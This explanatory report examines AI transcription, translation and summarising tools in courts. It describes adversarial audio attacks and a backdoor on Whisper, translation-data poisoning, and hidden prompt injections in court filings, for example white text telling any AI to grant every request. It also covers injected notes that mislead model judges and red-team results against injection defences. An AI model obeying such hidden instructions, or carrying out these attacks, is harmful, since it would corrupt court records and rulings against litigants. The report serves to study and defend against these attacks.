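A court that keeps the audio can check a disputed transcript against it, but reading the transcript changes what people hear, an effect psychologists call priming. *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there* (Fraser, 2017) used an indistinct recording from a real murder trial. The police transcript contained a phrase that had played a crucial part in the guilty verdict, and earlier research had shown that the phrase was wrong and that listeners heard it anyway. Fraser then gave listeners a phrase she had made up, which only vaguely fitted the sounds, and a very high proportion heard that too.

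Australian law allows juries to use police transcripts to help them understand recordings of this kind. Its safeguards rely on lawyers and judges being confident that they can hear the words. Fraser and Kinoshita found that such confidence is a poor guide to accuracy (*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, 2021).

The same thing happens when people correct the output of a transcription system. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, Harrington describes an experiment in which a system had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know". Only 40% of participants corrected the error, although it turned a denial into an acknowledgement. She also reports a case in which police thought a recording was about the weights of drugs, but an expert who transcribed it independently found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the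 gym.

Harrington warns that jurors who receive competing transcripts may favour the one they saw first, which is often the prosecution's. A party can therefore gain a good deal by getting its transcript in front of the jury first, even if it has done nothing to the recording.

### Consent to a search through Google Translate

In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora's car. Cruz-Zamora spoke Spanish, and the trooper used Google Translate to ask whether he could search the car. The question came out as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The trooper searched the car, and prosecutors charged Cruz-Zamora with two counts of possessing drugs with intent to distribute.

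In June 2018 the judge threw out the evidence. Zoukis's *Federal Court Suppresses Evidence* reports that the judge held that Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented and that the trooper should not have relied on Google Translate to obtain consent. The case summary *Officer's attempt to use Google Translate to get consent to search car* adds that the government had the burden of proving consent. The judge also refused to apply the good-faith exception, which can allow evidence that police obtained through a reasonable mistake.

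An officer who wants to search a car benefits if the driver agrees without understanding the question, and the driver benefits later from saying that he did not understand. Making the government prove consent deals with both incentives fairly well, because the officer could have called an interpreter and the driver could not. The record also contained the Spanish text. If it had contained only the trooper's English question and the driver's apparent agreement, the judge would have had much less reason to doubt the consent.

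### Which courts use these tools, and who checks

Since 1 November 2025, every court in the Indian state of Kerala has had to record witness depositions with Adalat.AI, a speech-to-text tool (Bar and Bench, *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*). Previously, the judge wrote down the testimony or dictated it to a typist. Once a deposition has been endorsed and signed, the court must upload it for the parties and their lawyers to read. None of the High Court's four published directions sets a minimum accuracy or requires courts to keep the audio. A separate Kerala policy requires staff to verify everything an AI tool produces, especially translations, and to keep detailed logs (Storyboard18, *No AI verdicts*). India's Supreme Court has used automated transcription in constitutional cases since 2023 (Global Voices, *When the judge meets the algorithm*, 2025).

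The Irish system is moving to a small pilot in which only judges and court staff may use it. They will use it to find passages in long recordings, since a hearing can last five hours, and the Courts Service tells them to check the text against the audio before relying on it. This seems a sensible limit. An error may make a passage harder to find, but the audio remains the record.

In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice is testing whether its in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, can transcribe Crown Court proceedings, after a pilot of transcription software for immigration judges (Law Gazette). The Ministry publishes figures on the tool's use in probation meetings, but Harrington and colleagues point out that these cover the number of meetings and the time saved, not accuracy. The Law Society's vice president wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check the transcripts (New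 Law Journal). Errors can also reach a court through other people's documents. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of such tools is harming the integrity of what they write.

The United States has no single rule. An Ohio judge told Court News Ohio that "Nothing is certified straight from AI" in his court, where the court reporter reads the machine's transcript while she listens to the recording. That is better than no check, but reading the transcript could prime her to hear the machine's errors as correct. North Dakota's state court administrator proposed audio recordings of every proceeding from January 2026, with optional automatic transcripts (Government Technology). California's Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that trial courts must give low-income civil litigants a verbatim record, by electronic recording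 if no reporter is available (California Courts Newsroom, *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable*, 2026). The ruling should give parties more audio to check. A bill in Congress, the *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set up a task force on speech recognition in the courts.

Spulak advises state courts never to use machine translation for court events or to explain legal rights. Under this advice, courts may use it for short, simple exchanges outside the courtroom and for drafts that a professional translator then reviews. The Connecticut judge who cited a Gemini translation of a Brazilian ruling would probably have fallen short of this standard unless a translator had reviewed the translation.

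### How a small change to a recording can mislead a model

A computer stores a recording as a long list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. An attacker looks for a list of small changes, δ, to add to the original recording, x:

altered recording = x + δ, with every change in δ no larger than a limit ε

Someone with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each number in a digital recording to make the model's output slightly less accurate, or slightly closer to a chosen phrase. Each change has almost no effect alone, but thousands of them together can alter the output while a listener hears only faint noise or nothing unusual.

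Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, could alter any recording so that DeepSpeech, an early neural transcription system, transcribed it as a phrase of their choice, or as silence. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that adding random noise too faint to hear made the attack fail for most of the altered recordings. Each altered recording also took hours to make. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid the changes from human ears beneath louder sounds. They also made versions that still worked after simulated room echoes.

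Each of these attacks had to be built for a particular recording. *Muting Whisper* (2024) removed that requirement with a single 0.64-second sound that stopped Whisper from transcribing whatever speech came after it. The sound acted as Whisper's end-of-text marker, so the model behaved as if the speaker had already finished.

Translation systems take text as input, so attackers use other methods. For *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), researchers sent many sentences to a commercial service and trained their own copy on the translations it returned. They then searched for inputs that the copy translated wrongly and tried them on the real service. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in an English sentence led the service to give the temperature as 22°C in German. Xu (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with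 Parallel Data Poisoning*, instead corrupted the training data by altering web pages of the kind that developers collect. For a system trained on 30 million sentence pairs, an attacker would need to corrupt at least about 1,800 pairs.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | Result | Did it work through the air? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, speech | A copy of the model and the recording | Chosen text every time | No |
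| Qin and colleagues, speech | A copy of the model and the recording | Chosen text every time | In simulated rooms only |
| *Muting Whisper*, speech | A copy of the model | Silenced it over 97% of the time | Not tested |
| *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* | The ability to send the service many sentences | Errors in commercial systems, including Google's, in April 2020 | Text only |
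| Xu, translation | Control of some web pages used for training | Over 50% success with 0.006% of the data corrupted | Text only |

### Attacks on current transcription models

The one-second sound reported in October 2026 comes from *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026). The researchers attacked 13 open transcription models, including six sizes of Whisper and recent models from Meta. For each model, they created short sounds that work regardless of who speaks next or what that person says. One kind inserts a chosen phrase and leaves the rest of the transcript almost intact, while another replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence.

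Adding the sounds directly to audio files succeeded in 97.6% of insertion attacks and 93.4% of replacement attacks. When the sounds were played through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car, in tests on a smaller set of models, the rates were 91.5% and 89.5%. Success rates fell to between 73% and 83% in a moving car. The attack also worked on five people speaking freely, though only against one of the smaller Whisper models.

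In one demonstration, a loudspeaker played a sound while an AI note-taking program transcribed a recorded meeting. The sound inserted "Next week's meeting is cancelled" into the transcript, and the program's summary reported the cancellation. A judge who reads an AI summary of a hearing could likewise read a statement that no witness made.

Liu and colleagues made the sounds resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Listeners rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for ordinary sounds. People in a courtroom might therefore notice something odd, but they probably wouldn't guess its purpose.

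The results do not easily apply to a court's system. The attackers had a full copy of each model and generally made separate sounds for each one. They did not establish whether the sounds work on commercial services whose internals are secret. But many products are built on a small number of open models, so a party that finds out which one a court uses may be able to download it.

A supplier could do more damage than a litigant. *GhostWord* (2026) tested a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. The backdoor worked about 91% of the time in Whisper Small. The model's word error rate on ordinary recordings stayed around 15%, so an acceptance test on such recordings would not have revealed the flaw. Further training on clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate only to 86%. Two other defences lowered it to 13% and 2%, but they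 raised the word error rate on ordinary recordings to 71% and 59%, which would make the model useless.

### Could a litigant do this in practice?

The risk depends largely on who makes the recording. When a court records its own hearing, a party would have to play a sound close to the microphone at the right moment. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. Microphones on counsel's table make that possible, but the sound would remain on the recording, where the opponent's expert could find it. If caught, the party would stand to lose far more than it could gain from one altered sentence. The risk is higher when a witness testifies by video link, because the witness's own device supplies the sound and nobody else is in the room to notice anything added.

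A party that submits its own recording has complete control over it, but also has simpler ways to cheat, such as cutting the recording, staging a conversation or using a voice generator. An adversarial example is useful only if the party knows which model will process the file and expects nobody to listen to it.

Discovery in a large civil case may meet both conditions. Suppose a bank has to hand over 50,000 recorded calls, and its opponent transcribes them so that lawyers can search the text. If the bank had altered the audio of a few damaging calls so that the system transcribed nothing, the opponent would have the recordings, but its searches would miss those calls. There seems to be no published case of this, and it would be a serious fraud. But the bank would have time, a digital file and a good chance that no human would play those calls. Ordinary transcription errors would also help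 the bank, since a search for "Bradford" will not find a call in which the system wrote "Brazil".

Compression and re-recording weaken such attacks but do not reliably stop them. Adding faint noise defeated the early examples. Liu and colleagues trained their sounds to survive echoes, loudspeakers and background noise, so a defender would have to alter the audio in a way the attacker had not prepared for. They found that brief clicks or claps over the start of a recording noticeably lowered the success rate. Such measures also make transcripts of untampered recordings less accurate. An opponent in discovery could at least transcribe the files before and after converting them to another format, and compare the results.

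### How a court can protect the record

Courts should keep the original audio, because without it nobody can show that a transcript is wrong. The audio helps most if the person checking a passage listens before reading the transcript. Harrington recommends independent transcribers who know nothing about the case, and wants disputes over a transcript settled before the jury sees any version. She doesn't think judges are well placed to settle them, since they are primed as easily as jurors.

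A person takes 4 to 10 times the length of a clear recording to transcribe it, so a five-hour hearing would take 20 to 50 hours. Indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length. Courts can therefore afford human transcription only for disputed passages, and somebody has to notice the error first. A party who was in the room may remember what the witness said, but a defendant who needs an interpreter, or an opponent searching thousands of calls, usually can't notice the error.

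Comparing the output of several different transcription systems is an inexpensive way to find passages worth checking. *Muting Whisper* suggested this defence because the sound used in its attack worked only on Whisper models. In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, Zoom's transcription ran alongside the attacked system and did not record the inserted phrase. This single demonstration does not show that commercial systems are safe. The systems also have to be truly different. Some products use Whisper under another name, and others, such as Distil-Whisper, were trained on Whisper's output. Two systems may also fail on the same accent because neither was trained on much of it.

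For translation, a human interpreter remains the best protection in a hearing. Interpreters make mistakes, but they can ask a speaker what he meant, and the other side can question them about their choice of words. If the court keeps the audio in the original language, each party can hire its own interpreter to check it. A machine can still produce a first draft of a document's translation, although a general chatbot that translates a party's filing may follow instructions hidden in it.

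### What a mathematical guarantee would cover

Some defences come with a proof. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019. It applies to a system that chooses among fixed answers, such as whether a disputed word is "did" or "didn't". The court's expert makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the system on all of them and reports the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p (more than one half), no change to the recording smaller than R can alter the result:

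R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The expert measures the size of a change by squaring the change to each number in the recording, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Suppose the loudest possible sound has a value of 1 and σ is 0.01. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, then by the rule of three p is at least about 0.99, with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.023. An attacker who stayed within R and spread the change evenly over one second of sound could alter each of its 16,000 numbers by at most 0.00018.

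Liu and colleagues allowed many of their one-second sounds to reach 0.02 at every point, for a total size of up to 2.5. That is more than a hundred times R, even if one treats the added sound as a change to a second of silence. A guarantee covering a change of that size at the same p would need a σ of about 1.1, and noise that loud would drown out the speech.

The guarantee also concerns stability rather than accuracy. A system that transcribes every noisy copy of a recording as "Brazil" would receive a certificate for "Brazil" even if the speaker said something else. The certificate covers small numerical changes to a given recording, but not a witness who answers in different words or a second recording made on another phone. If two people record a staged conversation, they have not altered any earlier recording, so the certificate would apply to their recording just as it would to a genuine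 one.

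## Can a party write instructions to the AI that reads its filing?

A party needs only a word processor to attack a tool that reads filings, because the party writes the whole input and the court has to accept it. Corrupting a transcript takes a specially made sound and usually a copy of the model. In 2026 judges in Brazil and Connecticut punished people who had hidden instructions to AI systems in their court papers. A party can also word a filing so that a model favours its side without hiding any text, and that breaks no rule as long as the filing is honest.

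### How a filing can become a command

When a clerk asks a language model to summarise a PDF, the software usually extracts the characters stored in the file and drops their colour, size and position. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's article for Brazilian lawyers, suggests checking what the model receives by selecting everything in the PDF, copying it and pasting it into a plain text editor. White letters on a white page then appear in black, along with tiny type and text outside the margins. Software that recognises letters from an image of the page would miss white text, but most systems use it only when the file contains no stored text.

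The software then joins the operator's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the filing into "a single undivided stream of text" (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*), and the model predicts what should come next. Markers show where the filing begins, and developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. That training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in the filing, but cannot rule it out. A database can receive a command separately from the data it applies to, so a name typed into a form never runs as a command, but language models have no separate channel for data.

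Developers also cannot train a model to skip every order it finds in a document, because a good summary has to report the requests, obligations and orders in a filing. Appeals end by asking the court to grant relief, contracts oblige the parties to do things, and a judgment attached as an exhibit is full of orders.

Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the courts, lists other places for hidden instructions in its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), including attachments, comments, file metadata and images that software converts to text. It distinguishes attacks meant to make the tool leak confidential data from those meant to make it write a slanted summary. A filter on the output can often stop a leak because the court knows in advance what must not appear, but a slanted summary is much harder to filter out because it can look impartial.

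### Two labour cases in Brazil

On 12 May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for overtime, severance and hazard pay worth about R$842,500. The worker's two lawyers had used white text in the petition to instruct any AI system to answer it superficially and not to challenge its documents. Answering a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's tasks, so the most likely target was opposing counsel's software, although the judge thought the lawyers were also targeting the court's tools. The defendant never responded to the claim, so nobody drafted a defence, with or without AI.

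The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250, which is half the legal maximum. The ruling relied on the duty of good faith in Brazil's code of civil procedure and on the code's penalties for acts that offend the dignity of the court. The code normally leaves the bar to discipline lawyers for such acts, but the judge held that this rule protects lawyers representing a client and does not cover sabotage. The judge also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI system read it.

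Accounts differ on how the prompt injection was discovered. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, credits Galileu, a generative AI tool that Brazil's labour courts share, and cites a news report that it raised an alert and blocked the suspicious passage. Sagin writes that the judge noticed oddities in the document while studying the case. Both accounts may be true.

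In a separate case in Bahia, a motorcycle courier's lawyer signed an appeal to the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the state's labour appeal court, on 6 May, six days before the Parauapebas judgment. According to the ruling in that case, Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" but highlighted only the last two words of a hidden sentence. Staff pasted the appeal into Microsoft Word and found the whole sentence, an instruction to grant every request in the appeal, in white type below the lawyer's name.

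The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith, plus R$30,000 for offending the dignity of the court, and referred the matter to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The lead judge wanted the courier to share the fines, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in the misconduct. The court then decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the courier overtime that the lower court had refused.

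Brazil's Supreme Court had its first such case in September. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hiding commands in a petition (Pontes 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). The lawyer admitted the tactic and said he had acted out of anguish, while Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes (Macia 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*). The Parauapebas lawyers paid about seventeen times as much for similar conduct, mainly because their judge tied the fine to the size of the claim.

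### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for a default judgment that included instructions to AI systems in white three-point text. The instructions were to agree with the filing and to treat the clerk's earlier denial of a similar motion as an error.

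404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court, not software, found the hidden text after noticing that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions could not have affected a ruling. After a warning from Judge Walter Spader Jr., Elliott hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

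Elliott said the instructions were a test of whether anyone at the court was reading the filings, since some orders contained only the word "denied". The judge did not find this explanation credible. The worry is reasonable, though, because a litigant usually can't tell whether a judge or a program has read a filing.

In June, Connecticut had adopted rules that require anyone who files a document to verify the citations and evidence an AI system produced. Berman quotes Judge Spader's explanation that such rules deal with unreliable output and do not cover people who manipulate the input. The judge relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority to protect its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

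He imposed no fine, but withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. The law firm Alston & Bird expects the switch to paper to prevent further injections. Elliott told 404 Media that pale grey text could survive on paper and reach a computer when the courthouse scans it. He is probably right, because white letters disappear when a document is printed but faint grey ones may not, and software that converts scans to text may pick them up.

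### Attempts that nobody noticed

By November 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). Luis Felipe Salomão, one of its judges, said that all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud. Sagin, writing about Brazilian courts generally, found little sign in public documents of automatic filters and thought that most protection came from human review and logs.

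The 40 filings show that some people try this and get caught, but not how many succeed. If the court catches every attempt, there were 40, and if it catches one in ten, there were 400. The known cases mostly involve white text on a white page, one of the crudest methods, as we would expect if courts catch only crude attempts. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, reports cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba under a headline that calls them the tip of the iceberg, which may be true, but a count of detected attempts cannot confirm it.

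A court could estimate the total by using two methods of detection separately and seeing how far their results overlap:

estimated total ≈ (found by the first method × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose a scanner flags 40 filings with hidden commands, clerks who compare the printed pages with the extracted text find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the two methods found 50 different filings, so both missed about 10. This assumes that the clerks are as likely to find an attempt the scanner missed as one it caught. In practice, both methods will find white text easily and often miss the same subtle attempts, so the true total would probably be higher.

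A court can also plant test filings that contain hidden commands and count how many its staff and software catch. The resulting detection rate applies only to the kinds of command the court thought to include.

### Attacks on models that act as judges

A hidden command that a court misses may still fail to influence an AI. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when the journalists asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one trial of one model, and a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of the real cause.

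*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested models more systematically, though not on legal cases. Each model had to choose the better of two answers to a question. Four of the main models were general language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Fourteen were decision models, a cheaper kind that returns a probability for each option without writing text.

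For 300 of the questions, Subramanian added a short note to the worse answer and counted how many previously correct verdicts changed. One kind of note was a false statement to the evaluator that someone had checked the answer and found it correct. All the models had instructions to ignore claims about grading inside the answers. This note reversed 0% to 4.7% of correct verdicts for five decision models and 16.7% to 49% for the other nine. For the four main language models, it reversed 0.4% to 2.3%.

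| Judge | Correct verdicts without a note, on one benchmark | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| Mercury-Decide | 88.5% | 49.0% |
| DReX-Max | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 67.3% | 77.3% |

An acceptance test that measured only accuracy would have rated Mercury-Decide and DReX-Max as equals, yet the injected note reversed about half of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and none of DReX-Max's. Haiku was much less accurate than Mercury-Decide but far harder to mislead. Subramanian found that two public rankings of decision models predicted a model's accuracy as a judge well, but neither measures resistance to injected notes.

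Some models did better under attack. Haiku's accuracy on the test questions rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the worse answer carried the note, probably because it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. A court could not rely on this effect. The courier in Bahia knew nothing about the hidden sentence and deserved his overtime, and a model that counted the sentence against him would have reached the wrong result for a different reason.

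Changing how a model judges can protect it against one attack but make it more vulnerable to another. Subramanian also had the decision models grade each answer separately against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The note then succeeded less often against all but one of the vulnerable models. But for DReX-Max, which the note had never misled, a different attack that imitated a system message reversed 21.7% of correct verdicts, up from 5.1%.

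The low figures may understate the risk. DReX-Max had only about 250 correct verdicts that the note could overturn, so by the rule of three its true failure rate on this note could still be about 1%. Subramanian also used three fixed notes and did not tune them to any model. Raina, Liusie and Gales showed in 2024 that an attacker can search for short phrases that raise a model's scores for almost any text, and that phrases found on one model can work on others. A litigant who does not know which model the court uses could therefore still prepare an attack.

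### Influence that everyone can read

Subramanian's notes did not depend on being hidden, because a model that reads extracted text receives the same words whether they were white or black on the page. Judge Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words. A party could therefore put a paragraph for AI readers in its brief, and some models might give it as much weight as they gave the notes.

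Most lawyers would consider written instructions to the AI too obvious and would influence it through style instead. Subramanian tested the effect of style using pairs of answers from an existing collection, in which researchers had rewritten one answer without meaning to change its substance. Fake citations changed about 30% of each language model's verdicts, including those of Opus with reasoning. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since Subramanian did not have the language models repeat their verdicts.

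Tone mattered more. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, frightened or sad changed between 58% and 91% of the language models' verdicts. GPT-5.6 and Opus checked whether the rewrites changed the substance, and excluding those that failed made little difference to the results. In court, this would put an upset litigant who writes without a lawyer at a disadvantage compared with a party who can pay someone to make the same complaint sound calm.

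The models were good at detecting bad reasoning. When the researchers inserted a fallacy into the better answer, Haiku correctly changed its verdict 97% of the time and Opus 93%. The weaker judges were also affected by the order of the two answers. On one benchmark, Haiku changed 29.3% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, while the models that reasoned first changed at most 2.6%. A court can address the order effect by running the model in both orders, but it has no equally simple correction for tone.

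A party can also look for an effective style by trial and error. Suppose that rewording a brief without changing its arguments shifts a model's estimate of the party's chance of winning, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the average draft scores 50%, the best of 20 drafts will score about 59%, because the highest of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will score about 63%. Such a gain would rarely change the outcome of a one-sided case but could easily decide a close one. If both sides did this, the effects would roughly cancel out, but a party that did not know which model would read its brief, or could not afford the work, would be at a disadvantage.

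Lawyers have always written for the judge they expect to get, and it is not misconduct to use a calm tone, revise a filing twenty times, or cite a real source that is only loosely relevant. Fake citations remain misconduct in any filing.

### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, already use an AI system to draft decisions. The association trained its AI arbitrator on about 1,500 awards from construction disputes and introduced it in November 2025. A case goes through four steps:

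1. Both parties agree to use the system, and the case is decided on documents alone.
2. The system summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

Having the parties check the summaries is the best safeguard against motivated parties, because a contractor whose strongest point is missing has every reason to complain. The check is weaker against exaggeration. A party won't object to a summary that makes its argument sound better than its own brief did, so its opponent would have to see that summary too. The parties also can't check how much weight the draft gives to each point, which is what style and tone would affect.

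Using only documents simplifies the system's task but gives the parties more influence, because almost everything the system receives about a dispute is text that one side chose or wrote. In a hearing, an arbitrator can question a witness whose written statement seems too polished.

The training data also limit what an accuracy figure for the AI arbitrator could mean. The parties in those 1,500 disputes wrote for human arbitrators. If the association withheld some of the awards from training and the system reproduced most of their outcomes, that would show how well it handles filings by people who did not expect an AI system to read them. Parties who use the system now know that it will read their filings. Testing its resistance to attack would require filings that skilled lawyers wrote to mislead this particular system.

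The association announced the service with plans to extend it in 2026 to other industries and larger claims. A party to a larger dispute has more reason to pay for 100 drafts, so a test result from small construction cases would not carry over to larger ones.

The last step depends on the human arbitrator. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Parties who agreed to an AI draft would probably find that argument harder to make, since they accepted some reliance in advance. They would have to show that the arbitrator did not meaningfully review the draft, which could be difficult because a signed award looks much the same after ten minutes of review as after a day.

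### Which defences work when nothing is hidden?

Removing hidden text takes little effort and deals with most of the known cases. Software can turn each page into an image, recognise the letters a person would see, and flag any text that appears only in the file. It cannot delete every invisible layer, because scanned documents often have one that makes them searchable. The CNJ recommends keeping suspicious text away from the model, recording the reason and saving the passage for a person to review, since deleting it would destroy evidence of an attempted fraud. These measures do not address a visible paragraph written to AI systems, or a brief that a party has tuned to appeal to a model.

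Detection software can also look for visible commands. Galileu's alert in Bahia was about the imperative wording of the hidden sentence, and a similar check could flag a paragraph addressed to an AI reader. It would miss a calm, well-organised brief selected as the best of 20 drafts, because that brief contains no commands.

Sanctions work through fear of getting caught, so they depend on detection. The Bahia lawyer signed his appeal before the Parauapebas ruling, so his case does not show whether large fines deter anyone. Judges in both countries based their reasoning on concealment and bad faith. A litigant who writes openly and cites real authorities has neither concealed anything nor acted in bad faith, and a rule against persuasive writing would be absurd.

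Rules on the form of the output work better against lawful influence. The CNJ recommends that a summarising tool fill in fixed fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, with a page reference for each. It also wants software to block or flag wording that belongs in a decision, such as a statement that a claim succeeds, in a summarising tool's output. A summary in this form leaves less room for tone, and a reader can check each entry against the filing. An omission is still hard to spot unless the party it harms sees the summary.

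Human review can work equally well against hidden and visible influence if the reviewer reads the filings. Sagin writes that a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) makes human review compulsory for everything an AI system produces in the country's courts. The CNJ warns that review can become a formality in courts with many cases unless the tool shows its sources, marks uncertain points and keeps logs.

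The order of work probably matters as much as the time a reviewer spends. People who read a transcript first tend to hear its errors in the recording, and a judge who reads a draft decision first may read its reasoning into the briefs. A judge can avoid this by reading the briefs and writing down a provisional view before opening the draft, but this loses most of the time the tool was meant to save. A court could ask for this in a random sample of cases and compare the judges' provisional views with the drafts. If the drafts favoured one kind of litigant more often than the judges did, the court would have evidence of influence that scanning the filings could not provide.

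## What can red-teaming show, and what can it not?

Comparing judges' provisional views with AI drafts can show how the drafts influence judges only after litigants have filed real cases. A court can find some weaknesses earlier by red-teaming the system, or having people attack it, before anyone relies on it. AI developers borrowed this practice from the military and computer security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation. In the largest exercises published since 2025, attackers have succeeded against every language model they tried.

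### How a red-team exercise works

A court that wanted to test a tool for summarising filings would take six steps:

1. Set the scope, meaning the parts of the system that the team may attack and the failures that count. One such failure might be a summary that omits a party's main argument.
2. Decide how much access the team gets. It might have a full copy of the model, or see only what the tool writes.
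3. Fix the attack budget, for example 40 hours and 500 tries.
4. Write down a success criterion before the attacks start.
5. Obtain a report of what the team tried, what worked and how long it took.
6. Have the developer repair the faults, then have the team attack again with new methods.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recommend that testers assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. This is reasonable for litigation because a litigant can rarely query the court's own tool but can often query the commercial model behind it, and a party with a large claim can afford many tries.

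Without a success criterion, people argue afterwards about whether an attack worked. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5, meaning that he or she had bypassed its safety rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Some failures are easy to define. For example, a program can check whether a system sent an email it should not have sent. Others, such as a slanted summary, are a matter of judgment. A court could ask another model to judge them, but Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges are unreliable and that attackers can fool them too.

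### How it differs from validation and cross-examination

A validation study estimates an error rate for some population of cases, while a red team picks inputs it expects the tool to get wrong. If 3 of its 300 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the tool misreads 1% of filings. If all 300 fail, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because the attacks were not random draws and the next attacker may try something different. Robust adversarial testing, in which the opponent chooses the kinds of case, still measures an average within each kind, while a red team looks for the single worst input.

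A red team can get a fault repaired before it affects anyone, but it has to work with invented filings and guess what future litigants will want. In cross-examination, the lawyer knows the real case and has a client who gains from any error found, but can only challenge an output that already exists. When a judge privately reads an AI summary, there is no witness to question.

### Twelve published defences

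Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist injected instructions, 2% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. The model would have passed an acceptance test that used only the standard set.

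The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part and beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios, they compared the participants with an automated search that had up to 800 tries at each. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison between the group and the search is rough, because hundreds of people had far more tries between them. But a court that hired the best of these people, or ran this search once, would have missed weaknesses in at least a quarter of these scenarios.

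Some defences also made the systems less useful. PIGuard, which screens incoming text, was the most resistant of the four filters tested, but attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still succeeded 71% of the time with it on. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

The researchers did not attack systems that fix their actions before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. That design could stop a filing from making a court's tool send an email or delete a record, but it cannot protect the wording of a summary, which has to depend on what the filing says.

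### Public competitions

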